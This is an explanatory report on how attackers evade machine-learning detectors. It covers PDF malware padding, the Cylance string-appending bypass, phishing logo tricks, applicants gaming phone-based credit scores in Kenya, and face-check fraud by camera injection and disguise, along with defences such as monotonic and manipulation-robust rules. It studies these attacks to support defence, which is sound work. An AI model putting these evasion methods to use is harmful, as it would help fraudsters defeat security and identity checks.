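Malware authors can pad files in the same way. A PDF file consists of objects, such as pages, images and scripts, and keywords that identify their types. Biggio and colleagues attacked detectors that count these keywords and compare the counts with those of known malicious and harmless files. Objects are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove, so the attacker in the experiment could only raise the counts.

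If x⁰ is the list of keyword counts in the original malicious file and x the list after the attack, the attacker looks for the x that minimises

g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

subject to

d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max and x ≥ x⁰.

The first term, g(x), is the detector's score, which the attacker wants to lower. The second term rewards resemblance to harmless files. Each xᵢ is one of n harmless files, and k is larger the closer x is to that file. The number h sets how quickly k falls with distance, and λ sets the weight of resemblance relative to the score. The conditions in the last line let the attacker add at most d_max keywords and remove none.

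To find a good x, the attacker uses the gradient of the whole expression to choose the most effective additions, and recalculates it after each small step. Against a linear model, this is a good word attack by a spammer who knows the best word. The gradient is the list of weights, which never changes, so the attacker keeps adding the same keyword until its count reaches the maximum, then moves to the next best one.

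Biggio and colleagues randomly split 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files evenly between training and testing, and repeated the split five times. They set each detector to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files. With full knowledge of a linear detector, the attacker could nearly always get a malicious file through by adding 5 to 10 keywords. A detector with a curved boundary between malicious and harmless files was somewhat harder to evade. The attack succeeded only slightly less often when the attacker didn't know the exact model and had to develop the attack on a stand-in trained on 100 files.

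Neural networks appeared much safer as long as the attacker followed only the score. The networks in the experiment produced a score g between 0 and 1 in a way that made its gradient proportional to g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 at a score of 0.5, but only about 0.001 at 0.999. When a file's score is close to 1, meaning it is almost certainly malicious, adding one more keyword barely changes the score, so the attacker can't tell which keyword to add. The resemblance term gave the attacker a direction to follow, and the networks then failed far more often. They had seemed robust only because the gradient was too small to guide the first attack. In the following years, other researchers testing defences for image models repeatedly mistook this kind of failed attack for robustness.

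The experiment used about 100 keywords and a small collection of files, and it worked directly with the keyword counts rather than producing real modified files. Biggio and colleagues argue that producing a real file with the desired counts is straightforward, but concede that this isn't true of every kind of feature. A commercial scanner might use features that are much harder to control.

### Cylance

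In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian company Skylight Cyber showed that they could get malware past CylancePROTECT, a BlackBerry antivirus product that used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the researchers analysed the product and found that it relied heavily on strings, the pieces of text inside a program file, and was strongly biased in favour of one game. When they appended a selection of strings to malicious programs, the product judged most of the programs harmless, although the added text did not affect how they ran.

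Skylight reported that the method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning about the flaw, gives the reported rate as about 85% and adds that Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. Even 50% is high enough for an attacker, who needs only one version of a program to get through. According to the warning, even an unskilled attacker could use the method, because it doesn't require rewriting the malware.

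BlackBerry (2019) denied Skylight's claim that the technique was a "universal bypass" and said it got past only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The company nonetheless added tamper checks to the software that extracts features, made the model detect when some features have a disproportionate influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance sent out a patch on 21 July, three days after Skylight published its findings.

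BlackBerry then asked SE Labs, a company that tests security products, to check the patch. SE Labs altered samples of common malware with Skylight's technique and some others, and the updated product detected all of them, according to BlackBerry's *bypass remediation independently validated* (2019). This is good evidence that the patch stopped the published attack, but weaker evidence about new attacks, because SE Labs had to choose its variations in advance and the announcement doesn't give the number of files tested or the number of harmless programs the new version flagged.

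The CERT Coordination Center doubted that the problem was solved. It thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering, because attackers had fooled similar neural networks for recognising faces and road scenes. It knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files made such attacks harder, although the PDF experiment six years earlier had provided some. It advised makers of security products to keep using older methods, such as rules and signatures of known malware, alongside machine learning.

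### Scores that cannot fall

Padding works only if harmless material can lower the score. A monotonic classifier removes that possibility. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) gives the definition: if no feature in x′ is smaller than in x, then

f(x) ≤ f(x′).

If the features count the things a file contains, adding something can raise the score or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it.

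The simplest way to make the spam filter monotonic is to set every negative weight to zero. The advertisement for pills then scores +4 and is blocked, however many ordinary words the spammer adds. But the filter may also block legitimate email. If a pharmacist writes to a colleague about the same pills and includes 20 ordinary words that each had a weight of −0.3, the old filter scores the email −2 and delivers it, while the new one scores it +4 and blocks it because ordinary words no longer lower the score. The operator can let the pharmacist's email through by raising the threshold above 4, but this lets the advertisement through as well.

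*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides and colleagues, 2018) measured how much malware detection falls when a detector's features are restricted. The researchers trained and tested their restricted detector on more than a million program files from VirusTotal, a service that scans files people submit. When it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, it detected 62% of the malware, about 13% less than a detector without the restrictions.

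The monotonic detector is worth its lower detection rate only if enough attackers pad their files. If "13%" means percentage points, the ordinary detector would catch 750 of 1,000 malicious files and the monotonic one 620. Suppose that padding always defeats the ordinary detector and never the monotonic one. The ordinary detector then catches more until about 17% of the malicious files are padded. If 13% is a relative figure, the ordinary detector catches about 713 without padding, and the two are equal when 13% of the malicious files are padded.

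Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, make a similar calculation for robust models in general. If all errors cost the same, a robust model breaks even when

z = A × p,

where A is the accuracy of the ordinary model, p is the share of all inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust. With 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. The result changes a great deal if attacks do more harm than ordinary mistakes. In the same model, if a successful attack costs ten times as much as another error, the operator can afford to lose about 8.7 percentage points of accuracy. Raff and colleagues also count the cost of training, which they say can be 100 to 1,000 times higher for a robust model.

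*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* describes weaker guarantees that restrict the detector less. A PDF file has a tree structure, and a detector might guarantee only that nobody can hide a malicious file by adding objects in all but one of the main branches. The detector can then make more use of signs that a file is harmless, but the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can add objects everywhere. According to the paper, stronger guarantees can also raise the false positive rate, because they cover more altered files and some of these resemble harmless ones.

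*More Is Never Less* (2026) proposes another design, which scores each string in a program separately and uses only the largest values. If one string has a suspicion score of 9 and an attacker adds nine strings with a score of 0, the average falls from 9 to 0.9, but the maximum remains 9. According to the paper, earlier spam filters also split messages into segments, but a spammer could still dilute a segment by adding words to it. An attacker can't dilute a string this way if the detector scores it alone.

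*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two ways to build a robust detector. Designers can use any kind of model with only features that attackers find hard to change, or a monotonic model with features that attackers can only increase. The paper also proves that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one after suitable processing of its features. The 13% loss is therefore specific to one detector and its set of features, and better features could reduce it.

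The same principle applies to detectors that watch a program while it runs. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* describes a detector that reads a log of the program's actions. Each new line can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious but never lower it. Malware therefore can't offset an earlier suspicious action with later harmless ones, and the detector can act as soon as the probability crosses the threshold.

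Monotonic models don't stop an attacker from removing or disguising the incriminating part. Microsoft says that evading such a model means removing malicious features. Spammers had learned to do that before anyone proposed the defence, for example by writing "vi@gra". In Dalvi and colleagues' experiment, replacing words with synonyms defeated even the prepared filter more often than adding words did. Malware authors can use widely available "packing" software, which scrambles a program's contents until it runs. A monotonic detector forces attackers to do this extra work, but existing tools can often do it for them.

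### What phishers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for signs of attacks like these among pages seen by the commercial phishing detector that sent its uncertain cases to human analysts. The detector judged how a page looked, including whether it resembled a well-known company's login page. The researchers examined by hand 100 of the phishing pages it had trouble with.

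Some of the phishers' pages had a blurred, cropped or stretched logo, or no logo at all. Others showed the company's name in an unusual style or had a pattern in the background. Anyone with basic image-editing software could make these changes without knowing anything about the model. In most research papers, attacks on image models calculate tiny changes to thousands of pixels. Phishers may not need changes that subtle, because a victim in a hurry may well type a password under a blurry logo.

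Simple tricks are also practical for a phisher who can't easily test his page against the detector. Changing the logo takes almost no effort, so he can make several versions and abandon those that fail.

The study shows that crude changes were enough to make a working detector's results uncertain. It doesn't show how often phishers intended to evade a model, since a blurred logo may just be careless copying. The sample also came from pages for which the detector gave uncertain results. Pages it classified as harmless with high confidence would not have gone to the analysts, so the most successful attacks are probably missing.

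Evtimov and colleagues, who examined deployed systems from the inside, concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. Raff and colleagues found that many well-known "real-world" attacks were academic demonstrations or reports from researchers to a company. They counted Cylance among the reports, because a criminal would have had the means and motive to use the flaw but nobody had necessarily seen one do it.

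### How much the attacker should know

Researchers have debated whether the attackers they assume are realistic for as long as they have studied these attacks. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek criticised the assumption by Dalvi and colleagues that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. They proposed instead to study how much an attacker could learn by testing the filter.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that researchers give imaginary attackers too much freedom and defenders too little. The attacker usually has unlimited access to the model, while the defender can change only the model itself. All 31 defences against evasion in one widely used software library either modify the model or filter its inputs. A company could also limit access, watch for suspicious queries or ban an account, but researchers who test a model in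 isolation leave these measures out.

Eykholt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. In the attack, a dishonest doctor or nurse wants to open a patient's file and makes other requests to hide the improper one. The attacker is assumed to have full access to the detection model, which the hospital's IT department would normally control. In a more limited version, the attacker still knows 30% of the hospital's access logs, or about 24,700 requests a week. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know about 140. Even with 30% of the logs, the success rate of the cover-up requests fell from 100% to 25%.

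An attacker with less access has to experiment, and the defender can see the experiments. The spammer who wanted the nine strongest good words needed almost 69,000 test emails. An email provider can notice an account that receives tens of thousands of nearly identical messages, each with a different dictionary word. It might miss a spammer who spreads the tests over many accounts, but the extra accounts cost money.

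Researchers on the other side of the dispute have seen defences fail as soon as someone attacked them seriously. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argued that it makes little sense to limit an attacker's computing power artificially, and that a fair test lets the attacker know the defence and query the model freely. Evtimov and colleagues, despite their doubts about adversarial examples, agree that a high score against a fixed attack proves little.

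Part of the disagreement comes from confusing an attacker's ability to adapt with knowledge of the model. Zhukov adapted Methbot for two years without knowing how any company's filter worked internally, and a spammer who tests words needs only to see whether his emails arrive. Defenders should therefore expect attackers to adapt in nearly every setting. Full knowledge of the model is a stronger assumption, and how realistic it is depends largely on where the model runs. Anyone could obtain CylancePROTECT and study it, so Cylance had to assume that attackers would learn how it worked. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against adopting robust models, but they make an exception here for the same reason. They describe Skylight's discovery as a repeat of the good word attack, and think Cylance might have avoided the problem if it had known the spam research.

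A model that runs only on the defender's servers reveals much less to an attacker. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attacks with full knowledge. But in the PDF experiment, attacks developed against the stand-in worked nearly as well as those developed against the real model. The results probably differ because of how closely the attacker could copy the model. Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker the right features and type of model, which an outsider might have to guess.

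### Text and code from language models

Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that a spammer could use a language model to turn a list of good words into sentences, so that the filter wouldn't flag the list as unusual. Current language models do this easily. They can also rewrite the advertisement itself in thousands of ways, which a monotonic filter doesn't prevent.

Spammers have adopted language models. Barracuda, an email security company, worked with university researchers on *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), which estimated that language models wrote 51% of the spam the company detected in April 2025. The estimate was 14% for emails that impersonate a colleague or business partner to obtain money. These percentages are approximate because software that recognises machine-written text makes mistakes. They also cover only emails that Barracuda caught, so they don't show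 whether machine-written spam gets through more often.

*AI vs. AI* (2025), by Microsoft's security researchers, describes a phishing campaign that resembled a good word attack on code. The attackers sent an image file containing a hidden program that led to a fake login page. They disguised the program as a long series of business terms so that it looked like part of a sales chart. Microsoft thought a language model had probably written the code because it was needlessly complicated and wordy. Microsoft's filters blocked the campaign anyway, partly by using signs unrelated to the code, such as emails that had the same address as sender and recipient, with the real targets hidden.

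Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described experimental malware that uses a language model to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software won't recognise it. It was still in development, and Google had not seen it break into anyone's computer. If the method becomes reliable, it will mainly weaken detectors that look for known code. The rewritten program still has to steal the same files or contact the same kind of server, which detectors that monitor program behaviour can look for.

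## Phone users who change their behaviour to suit a scoring algorithm in Kenya

Ordinary people also change a model's inputs when they have money at stake. In Kenya, digital lenders score loan applicants by how they use their phones, so an applicant can try to raise her score by using her phone differently. If she makes more calls to get a larger loan, the calls are real, so she isn't forging anything. But the lender's model learned from people who made calls for other reasons, and her extra calls may have nothing to do with whether she will repay.

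### Credit scores from phone use

Tala, one of these lenders, offers small loans through an Android app to people who often have no collateral for a bank. According to African Insider's *Common practice*, the app analyses the data on an applicant's phone and produces a score within 20 seconds. The data include how often she calls her mother and whether she saves her contacts under both a first name and a surname. Amanda Donahue, Tala's vice-president for East Africa, said in How We Made It In Africa's *How calling your mother can help you get a micro-loan in Kenya* that the company had learned over time how 10,000 data points mattered. It learned this partly, she said, by lending to people it knew would not repay and studying their behaviour.

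Calling one's mother can help predict repayment without causing it. Suppose 1,000 applicants call their mothers every week and 5% default, while another 1,000 don't call and 10% default. The lender then begins to reward the calls, and 500 people in the second group start calling their mothers. Their finances haven't changed, so 10% of them still default. There are now 1,500 callers, of whom 100, or 6.7%, default, so calling has become a weaker sign of a good borrower.

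Some borrowers study how lenders score them. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) quotes a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm over several months, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. It also cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which people listed wanting larger digital loans among their top five reasons for keeping savings in mobile money accounts.

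Borrowing in another person's name differs from changing behaviour to suit the algorithm, because the borrower forges an identity and needn't change any habits. MicroSave's *Making Digital Credit Truly Responsible* (2019) reports that 26.4% of Kenyan digital borrowers took two consecutive loans within 30 days, and calls this a definite indicator of identity fraud. That seems too strong, since someone could also do this by repaying a short loan and taking out another.

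### A rule that expects a response

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this kind of decision as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury designs a rule for classifying people. The Contestant knows the rule and can spend money or effort to change his features before the Jury applies it. Like a fraudster, he weighs this against what he would gain, but he can be sure of the result. The Jury wants to classify him correctly according to his original features, so it has to predict how people will respond to each possible rule and choose the one that will be most accurate after they respond.

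In the simplest case, a rule pays b for each unit of a feature, and changing the feature by d units costs ½cd². The number c measures how hard the feature is to change. Because d is squared, each further unit costs more than the last. A person might easily send a few extra texts, for example, but would soon run out of people to text. The profit from a change is

bd − ½cd².

One more unit brings in b and costs about cd, so the person continues until the two are equal:

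d = b/c.

If b is 10, people shift a feature with c = 2 by 5 units and a feature with c = 20 by only 0.5 units. The first shift raises the payment by 50 and costs them 25.

These shifts make the rule less accurate when some people can change their behaviour more easily than others. If everyone gains 50, the decision-maker can subtract 50 from every payment. But suppose half of the people have the costs above and the other half find every change twice as easy. On the feature that is easier to change, the two groups gain 50 and 100. If the decision-maker subtracts the average gain of 75, the first group is underpaid by 25 and the second is overpaid by 25. On the feature that is harder to change, the gains are 5 and 10, so subtracting the average leaves an error of only 2.5 for each group.

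Each gain equals b × b/c, or b²/c, so it grows with the square of the weight b. If the decision-maker halves the weight on the easily changed feature from 10 to 5, the error falls from 25 to 6.25. Lowering the weight also loses some accuracy because the rule makes less use of a real signal, so the best weight is usually lower than the original but not zero. A robust rule therefore shifts weight from easily changed features to those that are harder to change.

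An exception arises when the people who can easily change a feature are the ones the decision-maker is looking for. An employer looking for skilled phone users, for example, might do well to reward a feature that only skilled users can manipulate.

Calculating the best rule can be difficult. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for a family of "separable" cost functions, which covers the linear rule with squared costs. In general the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that even a rule that is only better than its close neighbours is hard to find, under a standard assumption in computer science. Another theoretical result favours simple rules. According to *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior*, for any non-linear rule, some linear rule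 guarantees the decision-maker at least as good a result in the worst case. This doesn't mean that linear rules are more accurate on average.

### Measuring the cost of a text message

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested a robust rule on people in Nairobi. They presented the experiment in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) and later revised the analysis as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, which the American Economic Review lists as forthcoming. To their knowledge, nobody had previously deployed such a rule in the real world.

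The researchers worked with the Busara Center in Nairobi to recruit 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Each participant installed an app called Smart Sensing, which ran in the background and recorded over 1,000 features, such as the number of calls and texts, the apps used and the battery level. Because financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, the app set a "challenge" each week and paid people according to a rule.

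Payments usually ranged from 50 to 1,000 Kenyan shillings a week, or about $0.50 to $10, according to the online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026). The maximum was 250 shillings until October 2019, when the researchers received more funding. The average payment was about the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time.

During the first 19 weeks, the researchers measured how hard it was to change each behaviour. In some weeks, a participant received a fixed payment regardless of how they used the phone. In other weeks, the app offered a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. Some amounts were negative, so participants lost money for each call or text.

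The difference between a person's behaviour in paid and unpaid weeks gives d, and the formula d = b/c then gives c. For each shilling offered per text, participants sent about 24.5 more texts a week, so c is roughly 1/24.5, or 0.04. This particular estimate is imprecise, but the responses to all the offers together were much too strong to be due to chance. The researchers then combined the data in a single model, which gave these costs:

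| Behaviour | Cost of change (c) |
|---|---|
| Each text sent | 0.035 |
| Each text received | 0.037 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0.057 |
| Each call made | 0.48 |
| Each call received | 1.11 |
| Each different person who texts the participant | 6.04 |
| Each second of the average evening call | 19,761 |

By this measure, the number of calls a person made was about 14 times as hard to change as the number of texts they sent. The number of calls they received was even harder to change, because they had to persuade someone else to call. Averages were among the hardest features to change, though comparing a change of one second with a change of one text is somewhat arbitrary.

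People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier on average. A person at the 90th percentile of ability to game the algorithm found it twice as easy as one at the 10th.

### Secret and disclosed rules

From November 2019 to January 2020, the app offered people money to use their phones as a certain kind of person would. One challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants the app classified as high earners. Others rewarded participants for appearing intelligent, married or technically skilled.

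The researchers randomly assigned participants to a robust rule or an ordinary one. The ordinary rules came from LASSO, a standard method that keeps only the most useful features and assumes that behaviour won't change. The researchers also randomly chose which participants saw the full formula in plain words, along with a calculator that showed what they would earn. The others learned only what the app was trying to guess. Each rule had at most three features so that people could read it on a small screen.

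The two income rules changed the payment by these amounts, in shillings:

| Behaviour | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each call made | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Each text sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule puts much less weight on sent texts, which were the easiest behaviour to change, but nearly the same weight on calls. Under the formula b/c, a typical participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week in response to the ordinary rule's weight on sent texts, and about three fewer in response to the robust rule's.

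The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each payment with the amount they would have paid if they had known the person's true characteristic. The table shows the root mean squared error, which counts large mistakes more heavily than small ones, across all the characteristics.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. When the researchers disclosed the robust rule instead, the error was only 9.3% higher than that of the secret ordinary rule. Participants could still game the robust rule, since its error rose by about 11% when they could see it.

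When both rules were public, the robust rule's error was 11% smaller, a difference that would be unlikely if the rules were equally good (p = 0.021). The 2% difference between the secret rules could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.089). The evidence for any single characteristic is much weaker. For income, the disclosed robust rule's error was 5% smaller, but there were fewer than 100 weekly results for each rule, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.495).

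The researchers preferred characteristics for which the ordinary and robust rules differed noticeably, so the average improvement might be smaller for characteristics chosen at random. They also found mistakes in some of their calculations after the experiment had begun. They estimated that the median robust rule they had used achieved 90% of the improvement expected from the corrected version, so the mistakes probably made little difference.

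Their model ranked the rules well but overestimated the damage from gaming. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rules, but the actual error was $4.64. A decision-maker may therefore not need to know exactly how hard each feature is to change, as long as the estimates are good enough to make the rule rely less on the features that people change most easily.

A bigger limitation is that phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in either income or intelligence in this experiment. A rule that explains 3% of the variation has an error only about 1.5% smaller than the error from paying everyone the average amount, so even a little gaming could cancel the benefit. Björkegren and colleagues attribute the weak predictions to having observed a small sample of fairly similar people for a short time. A lender with millions of customers can probably make better predictions,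 so gaming could reduce the accuracy of its scores by more.

### Gaming and real improvement

Sending fewer texts doesn't make anyone more intelligent, so the participants who changed their habits to seem intelligent were only gaming the rule. With credit, it can be harder to tell gaming from improvement. A borrower who saves money to raise her credit limit also has savings to use if she loses her job. In Hardt and colleagues' model, the Jury would still aim to judge her by what she did before she knew the rule. Björkegren and colleagues recognise the problem, giving the example of an exam that leads students to study, but their model leaves out behaviour that affects the outcome.

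One way to include it is to compare the reward for a change with its real benefit. If a score rises by b for each unit of saving, and each unit improves expected repayment by k on the same scale, then after a change of d the score is too high by

(b − k)d.

If k is zero, the change is pure gaming. If k equals b, the higher score is fully deserved, and the lender has no reason to discourage the change.

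A lender can't work out k from past records, because careful people may both save more and repay more without the saving causing the repayment. It could find out by offering randomly chosen borrowers a bonus for saving and checking whether they default less often. It could do this for a few important features, but hardly for all 10,000 of Tala's data points. It could also use only features known to affect repayment, but it would then lose features that predict repayment without affecting it.

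### People who cannot afford to game

In the simple model, a person who finds it twice as easy to change their behaviour gains twice as much from the same rule. Two applicants who are equally likely to repay can therefore get different scores because one has more free time or a friend who understands the algorithm. The extra calls and texts also cost money, which is harder on a poor applicant.

A robust rule often reduces this unfairness because it puts less weight on features that are easy to change. But it is designed for accuracy, and if good borrowers tend to be better at gaming, the most accurate rule may put more weight on a feature that people can game. A good borrower who can't game that feature would then be worse off than under the ordinary rule.

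In one simulation in the online appendix, everyone was equally good at gaming the rule, and it stayed just as accurate however easy the changes became. But people still spent effort on changes that gave them no advantage over anyone else. A lender that looked only at its default rate would not notice this wasted effort.

### Secrecy and the right to an explanation

Many companies try to prevent gaming by keeping their rules secret. This conflicts with the demand that people be able to find out how an algorithm judged them. The European Union's data protection law, for example, requires companies to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems.

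Keeping the formula secret gave it some protection against manipulation in Nairobi. When participants knew only what the app was meant to predict, about 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the wrong direction. When they could see the formula, about 75% went in the direction it rewarded. Most of the individual changes were too small or uncertain to distinguish from chance, but the overall pattern suggests that people are bad at guessing what the formula rewards when they can't see it.

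However, a determined fraudster can test a secret rule for months, as the man with the 30 SIM cards did. Secrecy therefore works best against people who don't run such tests, including the honest applicants who have the best claim to an explanation.

The experiment also showed participants three features and a calculator, which is more usable information than a real lender might give. An applicant who received thousands of weights would find it much harder to work out what to change, but she would also learn less about why the lender had turned her down.

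Governments that use scores to decide who is poor enough for help face a similar choice. Björkegren and colleagues cite research on a Colombian programme whose eligibility rule became known to local officials. The resulting manipulation was worth about 7% of the national health and social security budget, and anecdotal reports described families hiding assets and even borrowing children. In Indonesia, a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to underreport them by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. An app that reads the phone directly prevents false answers like these, but people can still change their behaviour.

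Companies that rely on secrecy usually retrain their models too when behaviour changes. Retraining worked for Lowd and Meek's spam filters, but the spammer in their study kept using the same list of words. Björkegren and colleagues simulated people who changed their behaviour again after every update. In their example, the most informative of three features was also the easiest to change, and half the people found the features ten times as hard to change as the other half did.

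| Rule | Squared error on training data | Squared error after people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Robust | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The first rule relies heavily on the easy feature, and people respond by changing it. The retrained rule gives that feature almost no weight, so people stop changing it and game the others instead. The easy feature then looks reliable again in the new data, and the next retraining restores its weight. The rule was still swinging after 1,000 rounds. At each update, the company would have seen a small error on its training data and a huge one in use.

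The researchers chose these numbers to show a severe case. When they repeated the exercise with the costs measured in Nairobi, about four rounds of retraining brought the ordinary rule close to the robust one. After that, it got slightly worse at predicting income. It eventually became worse at predicting intelligence than it had been before any retraining.

A lender that wants a robust rule needs to estimate how hard each behaviour is to change, and a months-long experiment is an expensive way to do it. Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people, mostly online survey workers in the United States, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The answers correlated only weakly with the measured difficulty (0.30). In simulations where people could see the rule, one based on these guesses still predicted income considerably better than the ordinary rule, and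 predicted intelligence about as well.

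## False faces shown to identity checks

A fraudster who wants to borrow money in someone else's name often has to get past a face check. Banks, lenders and government agencies use these checks to confirm the identity of people they never meet. The applicant photographs an ID document with a phone and films her own face, and software checks whether she is the person on the document.

### From the camera to the account

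The check begins when an app switches on the camera and records the document and the face. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) examines a popular design in which the phone only takes the pictures and a server does the rest of the check.

Software first looks for signs that the document is forged. A liveness test then checks whether the camera is filming a living person or something else, such as a photograph. Next, a matching model turns the selfie and the document photo into two lists of numbers and calculates how similar they are. If the score is above a threshold and the applicant has passed the other tests, the company opens the account or makes the payment.

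The threshold has to limit false matches, in which a stranger passes as the person on the document, without rejecting too many real owners. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* describes a US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) test in which most systems had trouble setting a threshold for a chosen rate of false matches. Many also had trouble processing the faces on ID documents, especially rotated ones.

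An attacker can pass the face comparison by supplying a convincing picture of the right face. In a presentation attack, the attacker puts something misleading in front of the camera, such as a printed photo, a video on a screen, a mask or a wig. In camera injection, the attacker replaces the camera's picture with a false video stream. An injected video has none of the glare or paper edges that can give away a photo held up to a lens. Companies therefore sell injection detection as a separate product. Biometric Update's *2026 IAD Market Report and Buyer's Guide* (2026) describes it as a defence that works alongside liveness tests and looks for manipulated camera feeds and virtual devices.

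An attacker who can access the stored reference photo can change that instead. In September 2025, a Hong Kong court sentenced Tang Yu-ching, a construction foreman, to eight months in prison for altering the face images registered in a building site's attendance system. The false attendance records cost the contractor over HK$250,000 in wages, according to *Eight months’ jail for beating facial recognition system* (2025), a press release from the city's anti-corruption agency, ICAC.

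### The Shanghai invoices

The best-documented case of camera injection is a tax fraud in Shanghai. Two people had been running it since 2018. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives their surnames as Wu and Zhou. They bought high-definition photographs and identity details on the black market, then used an app to turn each photograph into a video of the person nodding, shaking their head, blinking and opening their mouth.

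One suspect explained that to deliver the video, "we used a special mobile phone to hijack its camera." The camera never started during the face check, and the government's platform received the prepared video instead. The check therefore accepted a video of an absent person making the kind of movements that a liveness test requires.

Passing the check allowed a shell company to issue false tax invoices to its clients. A business can use such an invoice to claim tax relief on a purchase that never happened. The invoices had a total face value of more than 500 million yuan, or about $76 million. The South China Morning Post reports the fraudsters' own earnings only as "millions of yuan".

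Prosecutors in the city's Hongkou district had charged Wu and Zhou by January 2021. Later that year, *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (Yuan, 2021) reported that the court had convicted the people involved of infringing citizens' personal information. Two defendants went to prison and paid fines of up to 70,000 yuan (about $10,800), according to Zhu's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*. Neither report gives the length of the prison terms.

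The accounts differ on what Wu and Zhou did. The South China Morning Post describes a group that ran its own shell company, while Yuan describes people who got invoice fraudsters past the face check and did the same for others on payment, security and shopping apps. The conviction for misusing personal data fits Yuan's version better. If Yuan's account is right, Wu and Zhou were selling a way past face checks, and the invoice fraudsters were among their customers.

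The materials for such a service were very cheap. Yan, Yan and Chen (2020), in *谁在出卖我们的人脸信息？*, found a seller offering 20,000 sets of face and ID photos at half a yuan a set. In April 2021, police in Hefei broke up another group that turned photographs into moving faces, which its customers used to register phone cards. One suspect said a video cost 2 to 10 yuan, according to Xinhua's *多地现“变脸”诈骗案* (2022). At these prices, the photos and video for one attempt cost at most 10.5 yuan, or about $1.60. Even if only one attempt in 100 succeeded, the materials for each success would cost about $160, excluding the phone and labour.

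### A wig and a forged licence

Between October 2020 and December 2021, Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey filed at least 180 false claims for unemployment benefits in California, using names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from the dark web. The state relied on a private company, ID.me, to check claimants' identities, and Jaklitsch got past its check without hijacking a camera.

Jaklitsch used fake driving licences from several states and verified them while wearing a large, curly orange wig, according to The Daily Beast's *Wig-Wearing Jersey Guy Scammed Facial-Recognition Company Used by Feds Out of $900K* (2022). He always appeared in a wig and beard, whatever the age or sex of the person he was impersonating, according to the blog Frank on Fraud.

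The licences apparently combined the victims' details with his own disguised face. If so, the liveness test correctly detected a living person, and the matching model correctly matched the selfie to the licence photo. The error was accepting the licence, so a more accurate face comparison would not have stopped him.

FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* reports that investigators first believed he had filed at least 78 claims, of which about 68 succeeded. The final figures were much larger. He sought over $7.5 million and caused losses of at least $3.4 million, according to *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California. In May 2023, a judge sentenced him for both this fraud and a separate one involving more than $1.2 million in pandemic loans to businesses.

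ID.me identified Jaklitsch in an internal investigation and reported him to federal law enforcement. Frank on Fraud found that he used the same selfies and phone numbers in several applications and had the benefit cards sent to one apartment. This repetition made him easier to identify, because applications that might have looked acceptable alone showed the same bearded man under many names when compared.

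A company can look for such repetition automatically by comparing each new face with those of all earlier applicants. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow this if no more than one search in 1,000 wrongly finds a match. At that rate, a service with a million honest applicants could wrongly flag 1,000 of them, such as people with a twin. NIST therefore requires a person to review any match before the company turns the applicant away.

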